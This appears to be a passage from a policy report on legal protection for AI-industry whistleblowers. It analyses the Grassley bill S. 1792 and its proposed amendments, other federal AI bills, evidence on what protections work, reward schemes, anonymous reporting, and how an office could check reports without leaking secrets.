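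If she worked for a testing contractor, the bill would protect her from retaliation by the contractor, since it does not require the danger to be her own employer's fault. But an internal report must go to someone who works for her employer, so she would be protected for telling her manager at the testing firm but not for telling the developer's safety team. A freelancer whom the developer paid directly could report to the developer.

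An evaluator at an outside organisation would find it harder to claim protection against the developer whose model she tests. Gitau and colleagues conclude that, on a plain reading, she is not a "covered individual" in relation to that developer. She could argue that the bill bans retaliation "directly or indirectly", and that a developer retaliates indirectly when it presses her firm to dismiss her. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, and some evaluation groups test models through unpaid partnerships.

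They propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and extending the ban to any organisation whose contract lets it influence that person's work. Congress has closed a similar gap before, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that act were dismissed, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of a listed company. Grassley and another lawmaker who helped write it objected, and in 2010 Congress extended the act to subsidiaries.

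### The proposed amendments

AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment support the bill and think it already meets most of the standards for a strong law. Their analysis suggests amendments under five headings.

| Subject | The bill now | Main changes proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Material scope | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a danger | Protect reports of the danger itself; add breaches of state AI laws; protect workers who refuse illegal orders or help a colleague report |
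| Personal scope | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | Add outside evaluators and their organisations |
| Penalties | None, apart from what the employer pays the worker | Fines for companies and individuals; prison for deliberate retaliation |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Include equity; presume retaliation within 90 days of a report; protect workers on visas; ban contracts that discourage reports; allow court orders during the case |
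| Reporting channels | Employer, authorities, Congress | Protect public disclosure in limited circumstances |

Removing the words about an appropriate response should come first, because it would help almost everyone who reports a lawful danger. Adding state law matters less in California, where employees who report a breach of SB 53 already have state protection, but it could matter a great deal to a Texas engineer at the same developer who may not be able to use California's employment law.

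Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas tied to their employer, so losing a job can also mean losing the right to stay. Most whistleblower laws do not address this threat. The visa proposal would let a worker stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while her complaint was pending, if she made a credible case that retaliation had put her immigration status at risk.

Under the aviation procedure, the Labor Department can already order a company to take a worker back while the case continues, which weakens the argument for allowing court orders during a dispute. But judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce the department's orders, so an express power would still be useful.

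The penalties would probably meet the most resistance. A company could pay up to 1 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be $50 million for a developer with revenue of $5 billion. An individual who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for a year, or for five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. Most AI safety reports would be about such a danger, so the longer sentence would usually be available. Prosecutors might rarely use it, as Gitau and colleagues expect, but the proposal could lose the bill Republican votes.

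They would protect a worker who goes public if the worker had already reported and seen no adequate action, reasonably believed the danger was imminent and serious, or had reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. These conditions resemble those in the EU directive. Classified information would stay excluded.

They describe protection for direct disclosure to the public as unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have some. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights. Extending that protection to employees of private companies would be new.

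### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue that Congress already has enough evidence to act. Sayidali and colleagues write that Congress does not need to wait for a disaster, as it did with finance, because the AI industry's methods of silencing staff are already publicly known. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a release from Senator Grassley's office that employees have "firsthand knowledge of practices that may jeopardize public safety".

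The bill has support beyond AI safety groups. A June 2025 list of supporters from Senator Grassley's office includes the National Consumers League, the National Employment Law Project and the Anti-Fraud Coalition.

Employers have reason to worry about the bill's breadth. Its definition of AI includes any "set of techniques, including machine learning" that approximates a cognitive task, which would cover much of the software that banks, insurers and hospitals use. The drafters tried to exclude common products with AI inside them, such as word processors, but they attached the exclusion to a different part of the definition. An employer's lawyer could fairly argue that the bill, though promoted as protection for AI insiders, would be a general whistleblower law for any business that uses AI.

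That may be a reason to tighten the definition, but it is a weak reason to oppose the bill, because the additional workers would mostly be reporting breaches of laws their employers already have to obey.

A better objection is that the bill could expose secrets. A worker could give the record of a failed weapons test to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill does not require their offices to store it securely. Congress could address this by naming a few offices with secure systems and technical staff to receive such records.

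Employers may also dislike having to guess what an appropriate response is. If a company delayed a release by a month and added safeguards, a jury could still think it should have done more. Deleting the phrase would help with this too, because the jury would consider only whether the worker reasonably believed there was a danger and why the company punished her.

### Where the bill stands

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The bill tracker wtfvote.us lists no action since then. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and supporters would have to reintroduce it under a new number and start over in committee.

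In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment would extend protection to contractors, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Its announcement does not mention AI whistleblowers. The committee says the text is based on the version it approved on 16 June and the one the House passed on 22 July, so the text probably includes a separate Senate amendment only if the negotiators chose to add it.

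### Other federal AI bills

Congress could also protect whistleblowers as part of a broader AI law, but several of the 2026 proposals would override state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower clauses, which Sayidali and colleagues welcome with more reservations than they have about Grassley's bill. The act appears to be the draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that draft would suspend state AI laws for three years.

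That could be a poor exchange for employees. Staff in states with weak laws would gain federal protection, but if the override covered SB 53, Californians would lose its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. A federal clause that protected only reports of federal violations would not replace that ban. In December 2025, a coalition of whistleblower groups wrote to support Grassley's bill and oppose federal preemption (the overriding of state law). The bill has no preemption clause, so a worker could probably bring state and federal claims together.

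Senators were negotiating a different proposal in September 2026. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that under it, companies would have to show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

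A federal duty like that would strengthen Grassley's bill if both passed. Carelessness that is lawful now would violate federal law, and an employee could report it without having to prove a substantial and specific danger.

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and plan many AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Their main proposals so far concern AI companies' duties more than employees' rights. In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). More independent testing would mean more outside evaluators, the group that Grassley's bill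 protects least.

On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Insiders would be valuable witnesses in such cases. Grassley's bill protects testimony in proceedings that the authorities bring but does not mention lawsuits by private individuals.

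Incoming Democratic committee chairs have also promised to investigate AI companies. They could take evidence from employees in January, before any new law passes, but those employees would not yet have the protection that Grassley's bill would give people who assist a congressional investigation.

At the start of December, it was still unclear what form the Democrats' legislation would take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a bill, so they will need some Republican support. Three of the six senators who introduced Grassley's bill were Republicans.

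## What is known about which protections work?

Researchers know more about what happens to whistleblowers than about which laws help them. Retaliation is common in well-known cases. Experiments suggest that financial rewards increase reporting, but it is much less clear whether banning retaliation does too. Very little of the research concerns AI companies.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

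*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* comes closest to answering this question for AI. Ethan Beri of the University of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND published it in March 2026. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, come from 15 industries and are mostly American.

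Beri and Baker usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news coverage and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the reports. When they could not settle a question, they gave a range. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and another three may have, so the rate is 57 to 67 per cent.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
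|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Made their first report internally | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
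| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Gained in their career | 17–30% |

There is some reason to doubt the finding on motives, because whistleblowers have good reason to present themselves as altruistic. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case. They also cite a study of 26 whistleblowers in pharmaceutical fraud cases, whose main motives were integrity, justice and altruism even though the law entitled them to a share of any money recovered. But moral motives were often mixed with others, and a law that excluded people with a grudge could have left a third of the 30 whistleblowers unprotected.

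A more serious problem with the sample, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that people get onto lists of notable whistleblowers because their reports succeeded and became famous. The lists leave out reports that nobody acted on and wrongdoing that nobody reported. They probably also leave out most people whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem, since that rarely makes the news. The rate of retaliation among all whistleblowers could therefore be well below 57 per cent. Even if the lists were representative, a sample of 30 would be consistent with a true rate of about 40 to 80 per cent.

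The study also can't show that legal protection works, because it doesn't compare people who had protection with people who didn't. At least 43 per cent of the whistleblowers worried about retaliation, but all of them reported anyway. A legislator needs to know how many other people that fear stopped from reporting. Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had stayed silent, but found too little to publish.

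They make ten recommendations for an office that would receive reports about AI:

- Pay whistleblowers a large share of any fine, and set fines high enough to outweigh the profit from breaking the law.
- Forbid retaliation, and offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
- Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or online, and secure the office's systems against hackers.
- Hire enough staff to process the reports.
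- Publicise the office, build trust in it, and advise people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

The death threats in the 30 cases are a direct argument for witness protection. Only four of the 30 people used a process that could have paid them, so the argument for rewards has to rest on other evidence.

### Evidence from other industries

Research on other industries doesn't give a reliable rate of retaliation either. In the pharmaceutical study, half of the 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. But all of them had filed lawsuits, so their experience was probably worse than average. A better study would ask a random sample of employees whether they had seen wrongdoing, whether they had reported it, and what happened next.

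The largest study on whether reporting reduces misconduct, published in 2020 and from George Washington University, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies. Companies with more internal reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, according to AIWI. This suggests that a busy reporting channel is a good sign, but the reports may not be what reduced the fines, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The study also measured how much people used internal channels, not the effect of a law against retaliation.

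Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective", citing a figure that they uncover 40 per cent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. This is a good argument for listening to insiders but a weaker one for any particular law, because the figure doesn't show how much of that fraud would have stayed hidden if the insiders had lacked protection.

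The effect of a protection law is hard to measure even with good data. If the law works, people should report a larger share of the misconduct they see, which raises the number of reports. But companies that expect reports should also misbehave less, which lowers the number. If reports stay level after a state passes a law, the law may have had no effect, or these two effects may have offset each other.

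The evidence on rewards is better. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review of experiments by Niklas Wallmeier, which found that people were more likely to report wrongdoing when they could earn money by doing so. The review found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral reasons for reporting. As real-world evidence, supporters point to the SEC's reward programme, which brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, though some of those cases might have come to light without a reward.

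Rewards may also attract many useless reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Some of the other tips may still have been useful, because cases take years and a tip can help investigators without earning an award. But critics say that only 30 to 50 staff sift the tips, which would mean at least 500 each per year.

### Which findings depend on a broken law

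Most of this research is about fraud, where a law has usually been broken and there is often money to recover. Rewards depend on both, so if a developer lawfully releases a dangerous model, there is no fine from which to pay the whistleblower.

Even reporting an illegal false statement might earn an employee little. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. If the state paid rewards at the SEC's rate of 10 to 30 per cent, which it doesn't, the employee would receive at most $300,000 for one violation, reportedly less than the median engineer at Anthropic earns in a year. A fixed payment, or a fund that replaced lost income, would be better suited to reports of dangers that break no law, but the experiments and the SEC's results provide little evidence of how well either would work.

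The George Washington University study has a similar limit. It counted fines and lawsuits, so it could not show whether internal reports had prevented harms that were legal.

Findings about how people behave should carry over more easily. According to the SEC's 2021 report, three-quarters of the people who received its awards had first tried to raise the problem inside their organisation. In most of the AI and technology cases AIWI has collected, people also reported internally first, and they usually went outside only after that failed. This counts against laws like Dodd-Frank, which protect only people who have gone to an authority.

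Doubt that anyone will act on a report probably also deters AI employees, as it does employees in other fields. At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study had this concern, nearly as many as feared retaliation. Ganz and Koch consider it the main deterrent and want authorities to have deadlines for replying to reports.

Deadlines matter more in AI than in many of the older cases. In Beri and Baker's sample, ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, long enough for a slow investigation to do some good. A false safety report may do most of its damage in the weeks around a model's release. Protecting a whistleblower can also take years. The US Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate the complaint of John Barnett, a whistleblower at the aircraft maker Boeing (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, 2025).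 Another three years passed before he gave evidence, and he died before he had finished. Grassley's bill uses the same procedure but would let workers take a delayed case to court.

### What AI employees say in surveys

No published survey gives a reliable figure for how many employees at frontier developers know and trust their reporting channels.

A survey by Movchan Agency found that 82 per cent of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt risky, according to *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of blacklisting and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. Nearly a quarter said their company overstated what its AI could do.

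Those fears match the forms of retaliation that AI companies could most easily use. But the 82 per cent covers concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so it includes people who kept quiet about a sales demonstration that made a product look better than it was. "AI workers" is also a much larger group than the staff of frontier developers. Someone who says nothing in a meeting may also still write to her manager afterwards.

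AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at frontier developers. It reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's whistleblowing system, but doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how it found them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group may be more distrustful than their colleagues. One former insider said a reason for distrust was that managers automatically learned when someone had taken the training on how to report.

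AIWI also ran an early anonymous survey, which Wilson and colleagues quote without giving a sample size. One respondent knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. This may well have been wrong, since federal rules protect some confidential reports to the authorities whatever the agreement says, but a legal right does little for employees who think their contract has removed it. Another respondent thought going anonymously to a journalist might work best for urgent concerns, although American law gives private-sector employees almost no protection for doing so.

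In its *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI writes that conversations with insiders gave it an "okay" impression of at least one developer's whistleblowing system.

A later survey may give better answers. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and opened it to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and reporting channels. AIWI doesn't ask for names. It screens out impostors by recruiting through what it calls verified entry points, including questions only insiders should be able to answer, and checking responses for contradictions. It plans to publish a report but not to compare companies, so the results may show how common distrust is but not which company's system works best.

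Interviews with engineers outside the leading developers suggest that knowing about a channel may not be enough. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes research on engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them.

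### Should an AI office pay for reports?

The argument for paying whistleblowers is stronger in AI than in most industries, because AI employees can lose so much by speaking. Beri and Baker cite an economic model by Yehonatan Givati, in which the best reward rises with both the wrongdoer's profit from breaking the law and the amount the whistleblower stands to lose. Both could be very large at a frontier developer, so Beri and Baker suggest paying a larger share of the fine than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent, unless fines are so large that the SEC's share would be enough. The reward must still be smaller than the fine. Otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the profit.

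False reports, the usual objection to paying whistleblowers, weaken deterrence only when they succeed. Suppose a guilty company has a 30 per cent chance of paying a $10 million fine and an innocent one has a 5 per cent chance. Breaking the law then raises a company's expected fines by 25 per cent of $10 million, or $2.5 million. If false reports raised the innocent company's chance to 20 per cent, breaking the law would add only $1 million, and more companies would find it worthwhile. An office with enough staff to reject bad reports can therefore receive thousands of them without weakening deterrence.

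The example also shows why rewards cannot make up for small fines. Neither figure would deter a developer that expects to earn $100 million from an early release.

Beri and Baker warn that a very generous reward scheme could backfire politically, because companies might cite it as a reason to resist audits. They suggest that legislators might introduce rewards gradually. That seems sensible for AI, because the law would first have to define violations clearly enough for an office to fine anyone.

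### Anonymous reports

Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably because the source lists favour famous people. All four got it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, who had both leaked classified documents, later lost it. In AI, by contrast, AIWI has documented 6 named cases and 16 anonymous ones, and says that anonymous reports through journalists now far outnumber public disclosures by named people.

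AIWI's collection isn't a random sample either, but it suggests that many AI insiders would rather hide their identity than rely on the law. That is reasonable when the law is uncertain, but it can make retaliation harder to prove if the company later guesses who spoke. An employee must usually show that her employer knew or suspected she had made a report, and if she took care to leave no trace, she may have little evidence of what she reported and when.

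Anonymity makes a report harder to investigate. An investigator who receives an unsigned note about a failed test will want to know which version of the model failed and who saw the result. A secure inbox like the EU AI Office's helps by letting the investigator ask the sender, but in a small team the answers may reveal who the sender is.

### A specialist office or an existing regulator?

Beri and Baker favour one central office for the whole AI industry. Its staff could learn to judge technical reports, and employees would know where to go. An engineer who has to choose between a consumer agency, a financial regulator and the police may choose wrongly or give up.

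Existing regulators can demand documents, bring cases and impose fines, which a new office might not have the power to do. Some also have experience protecting sources. A new office would also take time to become known. The reward programmes at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, both started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them. An AI office would have only a handful of frontier developers to watch, so it might receive too few reports to justify a large permanent staff.

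Nobody has compared the two arrangements for AI, so the choice is a matter of judgement. Ganz and Koch offer a workable compromise in which an existing authority would receive the reports, provided it has technical experts or can quickly call on them. They stress that some agency must have the power to act. For California, this could mean giving the attorney general's office a few outside specialists with security clearance.

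Whichever body receives whistleblowers' reports should publish how many it gets, how long it takes to handle them and what happens to the people who made them. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. If regulators and AI developers published such statistics, researchers could begin to measure which protections work.

### Advice before reporting

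An employee may not know whether what she has seen is dangerous, illegal or merely careless. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously question independent experts they help choose. Insiders are supposed to ask without revealing confidential information. Psst.org, a nonprofit, lets people deposit what they know and get help without going public. That could help when several employees each know part of what happened. Wilson and colleagues write that whistleblowers at Boeing had each seen safety hazards but did not know about one another, which made it easier for the company to dismiss their complaints one by one.

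Good advice could reduce mistaken reports and encourage sound ones. An expert might tell an employee that a worrying result is normal, or that it is much worse than she thinks. But her question may be too vague to answer without confidential details, and sharing them may be a disclosure that no law protects. OpenAI's dispute with the researchers it fired shows how an employer may react to conversations with outside safety groups.

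In the United States, a lawyer is a safer first adviser because of the immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but few lawyers can interpret a weapons test. Beri and Baker suggest the AI office could include an advice service. This would put legal and technical help in one place, and a legislature could treat a request for advice as a protected disclosure. The advisers should probably work separately from the investigators, so that an employee can ask a question without starting a case against her company.

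### Checking a claim without spreading secrets

An office would have to check reports without creating a new way for dangerous information to leak. An evaluator, for example, could withhold the model's answers and start by giving the office the test's name and date, the model version, the published claim and where the company keeps the record.

American safety rules for highly hazardous chemicals are a precedent for the next step, in which the office demands the record. Wilson and colleagues note that these rules already require employers to share trade secrets with the people who investigate accidents and audit compliance. Employers can ask those people to sign confidentiality agreements.

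If the company disputed the record, the office could rerun the test. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how one country might check another's models without stealing them, and a national office could adapt the method. The office would supply, secure and operate the computers so that the company could not rig them, while the company's staff would supervise so that nobody could copy the model. The office could use its own version of the test in case the company had trained the model to pass the original. Only the score would need to leave the room, although a cleared biologist might first have to judge the answers.

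The company might give inspectors a safer model than the one it had released. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the model's training and see whether the results roughly match the company's records, but companies may be able to fake those records, and researchers have not fully solved this problem. An insider could provide a simpler check. The same paper suggests letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has told inspectors. The evaluator could then say whether the model given to inspectors was the one she had tested.

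If an employee reports that her company lied about a model's safety test, repeating the test would show only whether the model is dangerous. To prove that the company lied, investigators would need the original result and evidence that the people who wrote the safety report had seen it. A dated message from the employee to her manager could be more useful for that than any new test.

This kind of checking works only if someone comes forward. The paper calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "unclear" because a violator could confine the secret to a few loyal people. That is difficult when hundreds of people build a model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. But as AI systems do more of the work of building and testing models, fewer people will be able to notice a false result.
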